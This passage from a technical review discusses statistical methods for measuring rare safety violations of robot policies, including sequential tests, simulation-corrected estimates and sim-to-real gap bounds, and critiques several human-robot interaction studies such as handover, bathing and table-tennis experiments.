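Rare violations still take many trials to study. If two policies differ on five starts and the same one does worse each time, the p-value is 0.06, so a significant result needs at least six such starts. If A has violations from 5 per cent of starts and B has none, it takes about 120 starts on average to find six. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference, so developers should report the whole table. If A does worse on nine starts and B on one, the difference is 20 percentage points in 40 starts but only 0.8 points in 1,000, with the same p-value.

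The same table can compare one policy in simulation and on the robot if each start gets both a simulated rollout and a live trial. McNemar's test then checks whether the two violation rates differ, but a large p-value does not confirm that they match. The table also shows whether violations happen from the same starts in both settings, which can't be seen from the two rates alone.

### Why repeated checking misleads

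Checking live results as they arrive and stopping once an ordinary test shows a significant difference makes a false positive more likely. If two policies are equally safe, a single test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one rises to about 19 per cent with ten evenly spaced checks and about 25 per cent with 20.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, used artificial results from pairs of equally good policies to demonstrate the problem. When they applied Barnard's test, a common way to compare two rates, repeatedly as the results came in, the share of false positives rose above the 5 per cent limit.

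A sequential test allows developers to check as often as they like. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as the winnings from a series of bets against "no difference". In each round, both policies run once and receive a score, here 1 for a rollout without a violation and 0 for one with a violation. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each round, the developer chooses a fraction ξ between 0 and 1 to bet that B is safer:

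**new wealth = old wealth × [1 + ξ × (B's score − A's score)]**

If B is not safer, the average multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 5 per cent chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. A developer who declares B safer as soon as the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, however often they check.

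In the example, with ξ fixed at 0.5, each of the nine starts where only A had a violation multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and the one start where only B did halves it. The other 30 starts leave it unchanged, so the final wealth is 19.2, just short of 20. If the start where only B had a violation had come ninth or tenth among the ten that differed, the wealth would have reached 25.6 after the first eight of those ten, and the developers could have stopped there.

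McNemar's test on all 40 starts was clearly significant, while the betting test narrowly missed significance. A test that can be stopped at any time is less sensitive because it has to limit false positives at every possible stopping point.

### Trials saved by stopping early

Snyder and colleagues' 2025 method, STEP, reduces the number of trials needed by requiring developers to set a maximum in advance. It is designed for trials that either succeed or fail. Before the first trial, a program calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be after each round if the two policies were equally good. It marks the least likely pairs as grounds for stopping, until their combined probability reaches that round's share of the 5 per cent error limit. This keeps the chance of a false positive within the limit even with few trials.

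The table shows how many trials STEP needed per policy. The limit on false positives was 5 per cent in the live tests and 1 per cent in simulation.

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, live | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, live | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, live | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
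| Putting a spoon on a towel, simulated | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges come from setting the maximum number of trials at values from 50 to 500. Raising the maximum added only a few trials. In the spill task, Snyder and colleagues compared one policy's performance on familiar and unfamiliar objects, while the other rows compare two policies.

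STEP saved more than half of the live trials when the difference was large. It reached no decision in the carrot task, which is reasonable because distinguishing success rates of 68 and 76 per cent would take about 490 trials per policy. The cube task is the closest to a comparison of rare violations, since one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3 per cent of the time. That task took 450 rollouts in total, even though STEP needed 32 per cent fewer than the next best sequential test.

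The team tested the towel task from only five starting situations, repeating each ten times. For each set of objects in the spill task, it used ten starting situations and repeated each five times. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other starting situations.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps the robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, uses the betting formula above and adjusts ξ after each round. They applied it to results from an earlier study that compared policies trained on one task each with a policy trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned. Each task had six to eight possible scores.

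The live part of that study ran 50 trials per policy on each of five tasks, or 500 trials in total. STEP, using only success or failure, would have needed 376 of them, and N-SCORE, using the graded scores, would have needed 286. In simulation, STEP would have needed 1,280 of the 2,000 rollouts and N-SCORE 598. N-SCORE would therefore have saved about 43 per cent of the trials on the robot and 70 per cent of the rollouts in simulation.

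On the robot, this saving came more from the graded scores than from N-SCORE. An older betting method, WSR, needed only 260 live trials with the same scores. But on RoboArena, the public comparison of robot policies, N-SCORE separated four policies in 1,419 live trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

These percentages also depend on how many trials the original experimenters had planned. Snyder and colleagues describe the 50 live trials per policy as arbitrary. If the earlier study had planned 100, the same early decisions would have given a larger percentage reduction in trials.

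Both methods limit how often developers will declare a difference when there is none, which differs from the chance that a declared difference is false. If only one new policy in ten is better, and the test detects 80 per cent of those, 1,000 comparisons will produce 80 true discoveries and up to 45 false ones (5 per cent of the other 900). More than a third of the declared improvements could be false. One theorem in the 2026 paper states the guarantee as a limit on the chance that a declared difference is false, but Ville's inequality supports only a limit on how often a difference is declared when there is none.

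### What a graded score can and cannot show about violations

A graded score is more useful for judging safety if it measures something close to the safety rule, such as the smallest distance between gripper and hand, because every trial then gives some information, even without a violation. Progress scores and success rates may reveal little about safety.

However, a betting test such as N-SCORE compares average scores, and the policy with the better average can have more violations. Suppose policy F always stays 5 centimetres from the hand, while policy G stays 10 centimetres away in 95 per cent of handovers and touches the hand in the rest. G's average distance is 9.5 centimetres, so the test would soon find that G stays further away on average. A developer who took this to mean that G was safer would choose a policy that sometimes touches the hand over one that never does.

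Graded distances can still reveal near misses, which would be a good reason to test a policy further. To estimate the contact rate from near misses, developers would need a model of how often a near miss becomes a touch. Counting touches directly again takes many trials.

Stopping early can also leave the violation rate uncertain. If a comparison ends after 20 trials per policy and the better policy had no violations, its true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, even by the ordinary formula, which doesn't account for early stopping.

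### Correcting a simulated rate with live trials

SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, combines many simulated rollouts with a few live trials. It requires a simulated copy of every live start, so that developers can measure the simulator's error and subtract it:

**estimate = average simulated outcome over many starts + average of (live − simulated) over the paired starts**

Suppose a policy has violations in 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated rollouts. From 50 paired starts, it has nine violations on the robot (18 per cent) and six in simulation (12 per cent). Adding this difference of 6 percentage points to the 10 per cent from the full set of simulations gives an estimated live rate of 16 per cent. The estimate is lower than the 18 per cent observed because the 50 starts appear, from the simulated results, to have been slightly harder than average.

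A constant error in the simulator therefore doesn't affect the estimate. If the paired starts are a random sample of all the starts, the estimate is correct on average however poor the simulator is, though a poor simulator can make it less precise.

The precision depends on the correlation between the live and simulated outcomes from the same start. This trial-level correlation is written ρ here and is different from the intraclass correlation. If the outcomes have standard deviations σ_L live and σ_S in simulation, with *n* paired starts and *N* additional simulated ones, the variance is:

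**variance = σ_S² / *N* + (σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S) / *n***

The first term is the uncertainty of the simulated average, which almost disappears when *N* is large. The second is the uncertainty of the correction. Live trials alone have a variance of σ_L²/*n*, so with unlimited simulation the corrected estimate is more precise only if ρ is greater than σ_S/(2σ_L). When the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation must be above 0.5. Below that, using the simulation makes the estimate worse.

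Developers can avoid this by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

**estimate = average live outcome + λ × (average simulated outcome over many starts − average simulated outcome over the paired starts)**

With λ = 1 this is SureSim's estimate, and with λ = 0 it is the live average alone. The best weight is ρσ_L/σ_S, which reduces the variance with unlimited simulation to:

**variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_L² / *n***

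If the correlation is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², and developers can reach the original precision with that fraction fewer live trials. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of live trials by 9 per cent, 0.5 by a quarter, 0.7 by about half and 0.9 by 81 per cent. When the number of simulated starts is limited, the reduction is ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*), where *N* is the number of simulated starts and *n* the number of live ones. Running ten times as many simulated starts as live ones therefore gives most of the full reduction.

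If A's results in the table of 40 starts were live trials and B's were simulated rollouts of the same policy, the correlation between live and simulated results would be 0.55. With unlimited simulation, the unweighted correction would save 16 per cent of live trials, and weighting it by 0.59, the best weight, would save 31 per cent.

In practice, developers have to estimate the best weight from the same few live trials, which can make the result look more precise than it is. Badithela and colleagues tested one such method, control variates, on artificial data. As the amount of simulated data grew, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, while SureSim's intervals still contained it as often as guaranteed.

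### The savings SureSim achieved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each live trial for partial success. Each analysis used 60 paired results and simulated results for additional objects.

For a policy trained only on a tomato, the correlation between live and simulated scores was about 0.70. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, a level of precision that would otherwise require more live tests. This is equivalent to cutting the number of live tests by just over a quarter. For π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 per cent.

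These savings are well below the 49 and 35 per cent that ρ² would suggest. The shortfall probably comes from using an interval that is guaranteed to hold for small samples. The corrected values range more widely than the live scores, so an interval that makes few assumptions about them has to be wider. The unweighted correction does not explain the shortfall, because the measured variances show that a weight of 1 was close to ideal for both policies.

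Simulated and live results are hard to correlate closely trial by trial because both the policy and the world behave partly at random. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in simulation and in the live trials, and averaged 20 simulated rollouts from slightly different positions around each live start. This average estimates the policy's chance of success from that start better than a single rollout does.

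Even a perfect simulator may save few live trials. Suppose every start has the same 10 per cent chance of a violation, and the simulator reproduces that chance exactly. Its results don't help predict which live trials will contain a violation, so ρ is zero and it saves no trials. If half the starts have a 20 per cent chance and the rest have none, a perfect simulator saves 11 per cent of live trials. SureSim benefits from a simulator only to the extent that the simulator's results distinguish risky starts from safe ones.

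In the same study, when the team tested π0 from only the three easiest starting positions, its average live score was 0.98 and the correlation between live and simulated scores fell to −0.05. The difference between those scores had twice the variance of the live scores alone, and no version of SureSim gave a narrower interval than the live trials alone. Estimating how often a safe policy commits rare violations could be similarly difficult, because nearly all its live results are the same and the simulator has to predict the few exceptions.

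If the simulator never produces a violation, the simulated average is zero and the correction equals the live violation rate, so the estimate is the same as the one from the live trials alone. In ManiGuard's changed clutter scenes, where the simulator produced no recorded violations, this kind of correction would have given the right live rate but saved no live trials. ManiGuard's correlation of 0.09 does not predict a saving, because it compares the rates of matched cells, not the outcomes of individual trials.

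The guarantee also requires the live and additional simulated starts to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional objects from a separate simulated library. For π0, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on the copies of real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If this gap reflects a real difference between the collections, it biases the estimate.

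### Weighting live trials by what simulators predict

Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulation without pairing individual starts. Their estimate is a weighted average of live results, in which the weight of each trial is a "bet" that the method sets before the trial. It uses a bank of simulators, each of which predicts the average result and how much results will vary. The bet depends on how far the bank's combined prediction *m* is from the current estimate θ:

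**bet = κ × |*m* − θ| / predicted variance, up to a maximum of 1**

Here κ is a caution factor between 0 and 1. After each live trial, the method gives simulators that predicted the result well more influence over *m*. It also tracks an imaginary wealth, which grows when live results fall on the side of θ that the bank predicted.

Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of any bias it introduces. This condition is hard to meet. With independent trials of equal precision, unequal weights chosen in advance always increase the variance, so any gain must come from how the bets respond to earlier results. The bets shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, which tends to keep the estimate near that prediction. This helps when the prediction is good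 but can otherwise make the estimate worse.

The team tested the method on a low-cost robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. Cameras measured how far from the target the bucket ended up. The "simulators" were collections of probability distributions covering a range of possible errors, and none modelled the arm or the task. With most of these collections, the weighted estimate was closer than the ordinary average to the robot's average placement error, especially in later trials. A collection deliberately skewed to one side did not help.

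The 90 repetitions of the experiment are weaker evidence than 90 independent ones would be, because they all came from the same 119 live trials. Each repetition used 30 consecutive trials and shared 29 of them with the next. The 119 trials contain only three complete sets of 30 that do not overlap. The team also used the same 119 trials to calculate the true average.

The method does not give an upper bound on the violation rate, which limits its use for safety claims. Growing wealth is evidence that the simulators' predictions are informative, but Chen and colleagues caution that it does not give the probability that the estimate is better than an ordinary average. Their robot test measured placement error, so it is unclear how well the method would work for rare violations.

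### Bounding the simulator's error from short tests

Developers can also use the robot to test the simulator instead of the policy. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this with small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. Their controllers were hand-designed, but the method could also apply to a learned policy.

They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state a fraction of a second later with the prediction of a simple model. After many repetitions, they took the largest error as the bound. The arithmetic is the same as for a record without violations. With 600 independent measurements, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.5 per cent of future errors will be within the bound. With 100 measurements, as for the four-legged robot, that share falls to 97 per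 cent at the same confidence.

The team then added random disturbances up to this size at every step of the simulation. They adjusted the controllers until they had 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of simulated runs would be safe. In hardware tests, the wheeled robots completed 40 randomised runs among fixed and moving obstacles without a failure, and the four-legged robot completed ten among fixed obstacles.

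This replaces many risky live trials with short measurements, but the guarantee covers only one step at a time. If a simulated run lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying within the bound, the whole run has only a 37 per cent chance of doing so. At 97 per cent per step, that chance falls to 0.2 per cent. A single larger error does not necessarily cause a collision, so the robot may be much safer than this suggests, but the bound does not prove that it is. Guaranteeing a 95 per cent chance that a whole run stays within the bound would take about 12,000 measurements.

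Random disturbances also tend to cancel out over a run, while a real error, such as a worn wheel, may always push the robot in the same direction. The controller may also spend much of its time in situations that were rare among the random measurements, such as close to an obstacle. The 40 and ten successful live runs support the method but are too few to rule out these problems, since they leave upper bounds on the failure rate of about 7 and 26 per cent, respectively.

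*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) used a related two-step method to set a lower limit on how well a real walking robot meets its specification. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), which cites Akella and colleagues, addresses the same problem.

### When the same people do many trials

All these methods can overstate the evidence when the results are clustered by person, but not all for the same reason.

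Pairing removes part of the problem, because a participant who fumbles with every policy mostly adds starts in which both policies have violations, and McNemar's test ignores those. But people may differ in which policy suits them. If the nine starts that went against A all came from two participants who disliked its approach from the left, the p-value of 0.02 would be weak evidence about anyone else. It is safer to count each person once, by which policy had fewer violations with them. At least six participants must then have fewer violations with the same policy for the result to be significant, however many handovers each does.

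Sequential tests are particularly vulnerable because they can stop before most of the participants have taken part. With bets of 0.5, eight rounds in which only A has a violation are enough to declare B safer, and all eight could come from the first participant. N-SCORE can avoid this by treating each person as one round and using that person's average score with each policy. The wealth can then at most double with each person, so reaching 20 takes at least five people, even if one policy always has violations and the other never does. STEP can't use these averages because it accepts only successes and failures.

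SureSim's correction has the same problem. Suppose six people do ten paired trials each, and the differences between live and simulated outcomes have an intraclass correlation of 0.3. An interval that treated the 60 differences as independent would need to be almost twice as wide. Developers can average each person's differences first, but that leaves only six values. More simulation does not help, because a simulator with one standard hand makes the same prediction for every participant.

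The weighted estimate of Chen and colleagues also assumes independent trials. They switched their robot arm off and on and let it cool for at least a minute before each trial, but there is no equivalent procedure for a person who remembers the last handover. The method of Akella and colleagues would need measurements from many people if the simulator's error included human behaviour. Six hundred measurements with one person could bound the error for that person, but the next participant might move in a way those measurements didn't capture.

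## Live experiments with people

A simulated person can be as simple as a motionless hand or as complex as a full body that walks, sits down and holds out a bottle. Studies that test a robot with simulated people and then with real ones usually report how often the robot completed its task. They rarely count how often it broke a safety rule with the real people, so most of their evidence about violations is indirect.

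The handover study by Zhang and colleagues had the most participants. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that wipes people's backs and legs with a towel and scratches their forearms, and *MobileH2R* covers a wheeled robot that takes objects from people. Two older studies matter mainly for their methods. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) used virtual reality to put real people into a simulator. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to play table tennis with a simulated player that they kept revising.

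| Study | Simulated person | Real people | Live trials per person | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A hand that stays still | 30 | 20 | Success in both settings, with a different mix of objects |
| Wang and colleagues | A seated or lying body, motionless during training | 12 | 8 | Targets reached, under different rules |
| *MobileH2R* | A whole body that moves and offers an object | 5 | 24 | Success in both settings, with different time limits |
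| Erickson and colleagues | A seated or lying body that holds one pose | 8, in virtual reality | 16 | The same task scores in both settings |
| Abeyruwan and colleagues | A range of shots copied from one player | 5 | Many, in training and testing | Single returns in simulation, whole rallies live |

### The best handover method stayed best

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods for choosing how a robot holds and presents an object. Intent-Handover generates a likely human hand pose from a written instruction and picks a robot grasp that leaves room for it. Contact-Handover predicts which parts of the object people touch. FC-Handover predicts the shape of the receiving hand and places the gripper opposite it. Handover-VA uses fixed rules to turn the handle towards the person. A standard motion planner then moves the arm, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies that control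 every movement.

| Method | Simulated success | Simulated success, live object mix | Live success | Perceived safety, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 57.4% | 63.3% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

Intent-Handover came first in both settings, but Contact-Handover fell from second to last. For rankings without ties, the rank correlation needs only the difference *d* between each method's two ranks:

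**rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]**

The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6. With four methods, the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that simulation results correlate with real-world outcomes, but 0.4 across four methods is very weak support for this. If the two rankings were unrelated, the correlation would be at least this high for 9 of the 24 possible orders. Their narrower claim, that the simulator identified the best method, fits the data, but a random ranking would also put that method first one time in four.

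The live ranking is uncertain below first place. In 150 trials each, FC-Handover succeeded 95 times, Handover-VA 90 times and Contact-Handover 85 times. Even if FC-Handover and Contact-Handover were equally good, a gap of ten or more successes between them would occur about a quarter of the time. The gap between Intent-Handover, with 110 successes, and Contact-Handover is much harder to attribute to chance. These two methods performed almost equally well in simulation, so a developer choosing based on simulation might have picked either.

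The mix of objects also differed. The simulated averages give equal weight to objects the robot can present in any direction, such as bowls, and objects it has to present in a particular way, such as screwdrivers. Each live participant received two of the easier objects and three of the harder ones. Reweighting the simulated results to match this mix lowers each rate by up to 2.6 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. Contact-Handover's drop from simulation to the live trials then shrinks from 9.5 points to about 7.

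Zhang and colleagues attribute that drop and the method's awkward grasps to sensor noise and errors in aligning the camera with the robot. They also note that Contact-Handover was the only one of the four methods that its developers had never tried on a physical robot. Both points are plausible, but the team did not test either separately.

### Live failures by type

The simulator sorts every failure into one of five types, but for the live trials Zhang and colleagues say only that the weight of real objects made drops more common.

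The simulator could hardly have predicted those drops. Once the gripper closes on an object, the program fixes the two rigidly together, so the object cannot slip on the way to the receiver. A simulated drop means that the object was wider than the gripper's 85-millimetre opening. The simulated drop rates of 3.2 to 5.8 per cent therefore measure how often the chosen grasp did not fit, which is a different kind of failure from the live drops.

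Hand contact would also need a new definition in live trials. The simulated hand does not move, so the robot causes every contact. A real receiver reaches for an object that the gripper is still holding and may touch the gripper on purpose. A live count would have to separate these touches from ones in which the robot moved into the hand.

The four methods ranked in the same order by participants' safety ratings as by live success rate. The ratings' rank correlation with safety in simulation, measured by hand contact, is −0.2. Participants rated each method once, after all their trials with it, so a drop or an awkward reach could easily have lowered the rating. Four methods are too few to establish a general pattern, but these ratings can't replace a count of contacts.

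*MobileH2R* reports detailed contact rates, but only in simulation. Its simulated people are much more lifelike than a motionless hand. A motion generator animates their whole bodies, guided by a language model that suggests movements to suit the object. When the robot comes close, the person waits about 0.2 seconds, then holds the object out. In the simpler scenes the person walks straight up to the robot, and in the harder ones they may sit, run, go downstairs or dance.

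The policy touched the simulated person in 6.6 per cent of the simpler scenes and 20.5 per cent of the harder ones. With hand movements recorded from real handovers, the rate was 5.6 per cent. The same policy's contact rate thus varied more than threefold depending on the kind of simulated person.

The live test, with five people and six objects, counted collisions, drops and timeouts together as failures. The policy failed in 6 of 30 simpler trials and 11 of 30 harder ones. Depending on how many of these failures were collisions, the observed contact rate was between 0 and 20 per cent in the simpler setting and between 0 and 37 per cent in the harder one. The simulated rates fall within these ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is weak evidence that the simulation matches the live trials.

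The success rates are not directly comparable, because the robot had 15 seconds in simulation and 25 seconds live. It succeeded in 63.8 per cent of the simpler simulated scenes and ran out of time in another 16.1 per cent. Counting every timeout as a success would raise the simulated rate to 79.9 per cent, almost the same as the live rate of 80 per cent. The same adjustment for the harder scenes gives 65.4 per cent, against 63.3 per cent live.

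The time limit is probably not the whole explanation. GenH2R, an older policy the team retrained for comparison, had the same extra time but did slightly worse live than in simulation. It succeeded in 40 and 30 per cent of live trials, compared with 46.8 and 32.9 per cent of simulated ones. The ranking of the two policies was the same in simulation and in live trials, with the new policy ahead.

The simulated contact rates influenced the robot's design. The team made the training demonstrations end with the robot in front of the person, so that it would not reach around from behind. Without this constraint, the simulated contact rate in the harder scenes rose from 20.5 to 31.0 per cent. We don't yet know whether the constraint also protects real people. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 270 independent live trials per policy, and the live test had 30 in each setting.

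### Touching a target and passing near it

Wang and colleagues used vision-language models to build the simulation. From a short description, such as a request to scratch someone's right forearm, the models generate a room, a posed human body, a position for the robot and a path for its arm. Other models check each part and send it back for correction. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate 1,000 generated demonstrations on 100 simulated bodies of different shapes.

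Twelve people aged 18 to 35 took part in the live study. For bathing, the team stuck 15 Velcro squares to each participant's back and legs and scored the robot by the share it removed. For scratching, the score was the share of five markers along the forearm that the robot touched. Each participant had two trials in each of four conditions, three of which used a learned policy. The simulated tests of the same conditions used 20 new bodies with two rollouts each.

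| | Bathing | Scratching | Scratching, arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated completion | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Live completion | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| 95% interval for the live average | 73 to 87% | 69 to 89% | 50 to 76% |

The intervals follow from the published spread between participants and treat each person as a single observation.

The simulated and live scores measure different things. In simulation, the robot completed a target if its tool passed within 2 centimetres of it, but in the live trials it had to touch the marker or remove the square. A scratching tool that moved along the arm 1 centimetre above the skin would score 100 per cent in simulation and zero in the live trials.

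The difference in rules may therefore explain part of the gap, and perhaps most of it for scratching. For bathing, the difference could also have the opposite effect, because a towel is wide enough to remove a square when the centre of the tool is more than 2 centimetres away. The team could measure the effect by recording the positions of the tool and the body in the live trials and applying the 2-centimetre rule to them.

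The simulated and live results are closest for bathing, where the live interval just includes the simulated value. This does not confirm a match within five percentage points, because the interval also includes a live average 13 points below the simulated one.

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how closely the robot had followed the written task description. When they answered the same question about videos of the simulation, the median ratings were between 5.5 and 6.5. For the learned policies on the real robot, the medians were 5.0 for bathing and 4.25 for scratching. Watching a video is different from being touched by a robot, which limits the comparison.

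Wang and colleagues ran an equivalence test with a one-point margin on video ratings of the generated demonstrations and the learned policies, both in simulation. They did not use the test to compare simulated results with live ones.

### When the person moves

In the third condition, participants moved their arm once while the robot was scratching it. The simulated completion rate stayed at 92 per cent, but the live rate fell by 16 points. A developer who had only the simulated figures would have concluded that the movement made no difference.

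In simulation, the arm shifted by about 2 to 3 centimetres, while real participants chose how far to move. The simulated shift was hardly larger than the 2-centimetre tolerance, so a policy that ignored the movement could still have passed close enough to many of the targets. A tighter tolerance or a larger shift might have revealed this weakness before the live trials.

The policy's training included no moving people. Wang and colleagues suggest adding them to the demonstrations, which their simulator already allows. A better view of the person could also help, since the robot's arm can block the camera.

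The study also tested a faster method without a learned policy, in which software estimates the person's body shape and position from one photograph and the robot follows a path generated from that estimate. This method removed only 39 per cent of the Velcro squares, because the software often misjudged how far the body was from the camera.

That error made the method dangerous for scratching. In one test image, the software placed the forearm 16 centimetres behind its true position, so the robot would have pushed the tool into the arm while trying to reach the estimated position. The team therefore never used this method for scratching with participants. A simulated rollout that supplied the body's exact position would not have revealed the hazard.

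Bathing and scratching require contact, so a violation would be something like pressing too hard or touching the wrong place. Completion rates do not measure either of these. In simulation, Wang and colleagues checked how often the arm strayed more than 2 centimetres from its planned path, which they describe as a possible danger to the person. It never did so across 100 simulated bodies in the bathing task. They do not report this figure for the live trials, and their policies do not use force measurements.

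### Real people in a simulated world

When a robot does worse with real people, the cause may be the people, the physics or the sensors. Virtual reality can help separate these causes. In the 2020 study by Erickson and colleagues, participants wore a headset and held two controllers, which moved a simulated body in the same physics program that had trained the robot. The robot, the spoon and the washcloth remained virtual, and the only change was that a real person's behaviour replaced the simulated person's.

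The team had trained policies for two robots, the PR2 and the Jaco arm, to help with feeding, drinking, scratching and bathing. They trained each policy for 50,000 rollouts with simulated people of fixed height who held one pose throughout. Eight adults aged 19 to 24 then tried every policy once. The success rules were the same in simulation and with real people. In feeding, for example, at least 75 per cent of the food had to reach the person's mouth.

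| Task | PR2, simulated person | PR2, real person in VR | Jaco, simulated person | Jaco, real person in VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

The PR2's averages in simulation and with real people are similar, but they combine two tasks that went better with real people and two that went worse. For the Jaco arm, eight participants were enough to reveal a serious mismatch. If its true success rate for scratching had been 48 per cent, the chance of failing with all eight would have been about 0.5 per cent.

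In pilot sessions with members of the laboratory, the robots sometimes failed to approach the person at all, and the PR2 even moved away. The team traced this to the simulated bodies, which all had standard heights and never bent at the waist. The team then varied the simulated torso height over a range of 20 centimetres, tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees and trained a new set of policies.

In simulation, the original and revised policies had similar success rates, so a developer could not have used the simulator to choose the better set. With real people in virtual reality, the revised policies raised the average success rate from 50 to 55 per cent for the PR2 and from 16 to 37 per cent for the Jaco arm. Participants also rated the revised policies as more successful, more comfortable and safer.

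The evidence for this improvement has some weaknesses. Participants had one practice trial before each task, always with a revised policy, which may have favoured those policies in the trials that followed. Bathing still never met the study's criterion for success. Three of the success rates for the revised policies (45, 45 and 42 per cent) cannot be simple shares of eight trials, and the paper does not explain them.

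Virtual reality could be useful for measuring violations because a virtual arm can strike a participant's virtual body without hurting anyone. Developers could therefore count dangerous contacts that they could never allow with a physical robot. Erickson and colleagues penalised large forces in their scores but did not report how often such forces occurred. People who cannot feel the robot or be injured by it may behave less carefully, so developers would still need to check a contact rate from virtual reality on a physical robot.

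### Revising the simulated person

Table tennis makes a further difficulty obvious. A person's shots depend on how the robot returns the ball, so developers cannot record realistic rallies until they have a robot that can already play. Abeyruwan and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between simulation and live play:

1. A player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. A program summarises the shots in 16 numbers, the lowest and highest values of each ball's starting position, velocity and landing point.
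2. In simulation, the policy practises returning balls drawn at random from within those limits.
3. The same person plays with the real robot, which goes on learning during the rallies while cameras record the new shots.
4. The team adds these shots to the data, recalculates the 16 numbers and returns the policy to simulation for more training.

The 16 numbers changed much less in the second update than in the first, so the team stopped after three rounds of training. The simulated player is still crude, because it never reacts to the robot's last return and its shots are equally likely to have any combination of position and speed within the limits. After the first round, however, its shots are based on real rallies with the robot.

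Five amateur players each trained their own policy and later tested it against alternatives in random order, without knowing which one they were facing. Rallies with the repeatedly updated policies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. The main comparison was with policies that had the same amount of live practice but only the original simulated player. Four of the five players had rallies 70 to 175 per cent longer with the updated policies.

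The improvement averaged over all rallies was only about 9 per cent. Skilled players have longer rallies, so they count for more in that average. The fifth player's results must have dominated it, and that player must have gained little or done worse with the updated policy. Neither figure alone describes what a typical new player would experience.

The main results come from people playing with policies trained on their own shots. Two other players also tried some of the policies. This is a useful check, but two people are far too few to estimate how well the policies perform with people whose shots they weren't trained on.

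The measures also differed, since each simulated episode was a single ball that the robot either returned or missed, while the live score was the length of a rally. If the person never misses and the robot returns each ball with probability *q*, the robot makes *q*/(1 − *q*) returns on average before its first miss. Eleven returns, or half of a 22-hit rally, correspond to a return rate of about 92 per cent, and doubling the rally would take a rate of about 96 per cent. An error of four points in the simulated return rate could therefore double or halve the predicted rally length.

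Developers can also generate human movement instead of recording it. Christen (2025) did this in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* for a robot that takes objects from people, which allowed training with about 100 times as many objects. In a qualitative study, users could not tell policies trained on generated movement from those trained on recorded movement. That is encouraging for training, but policies that seem alike to users can still differ in how often the robot touches a person's hand.

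### A violation rate that begins as an assumption

The simulators described so far identify violations by calculating how bodies move. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) instead describes a benchmark that tests whether a robot refuses dangerous commands. A simulated partner gives the robot commands, some of them risky. The robot can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or suggest a safer alternative.

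Nothing falls or spills in this simulator. If the robot obeys a risky command, the program decides at random whether harm follows, using a probability that belongs to the partner's "persona". The probability is 0.2 for the conservative persona, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0.8 for the risk-seeking one. The benchmark's unsafe rate is the share of risky commands that the robot obeys with harmful results. For any one persona, this gives:

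**unsafe rate = share of risky commands obeyed × assumed probability of harm**

Suppose a policy obeys 4 per cent of risky commands, whoever gives them. Its unsafe rate is 0.8 per cent with the conservative persona and 3.2 per cent with the risk-seeking one, although the robot behaves the same way with both. For a robot that obeys every command, the unsafe rate is the average probability that the developers chose.

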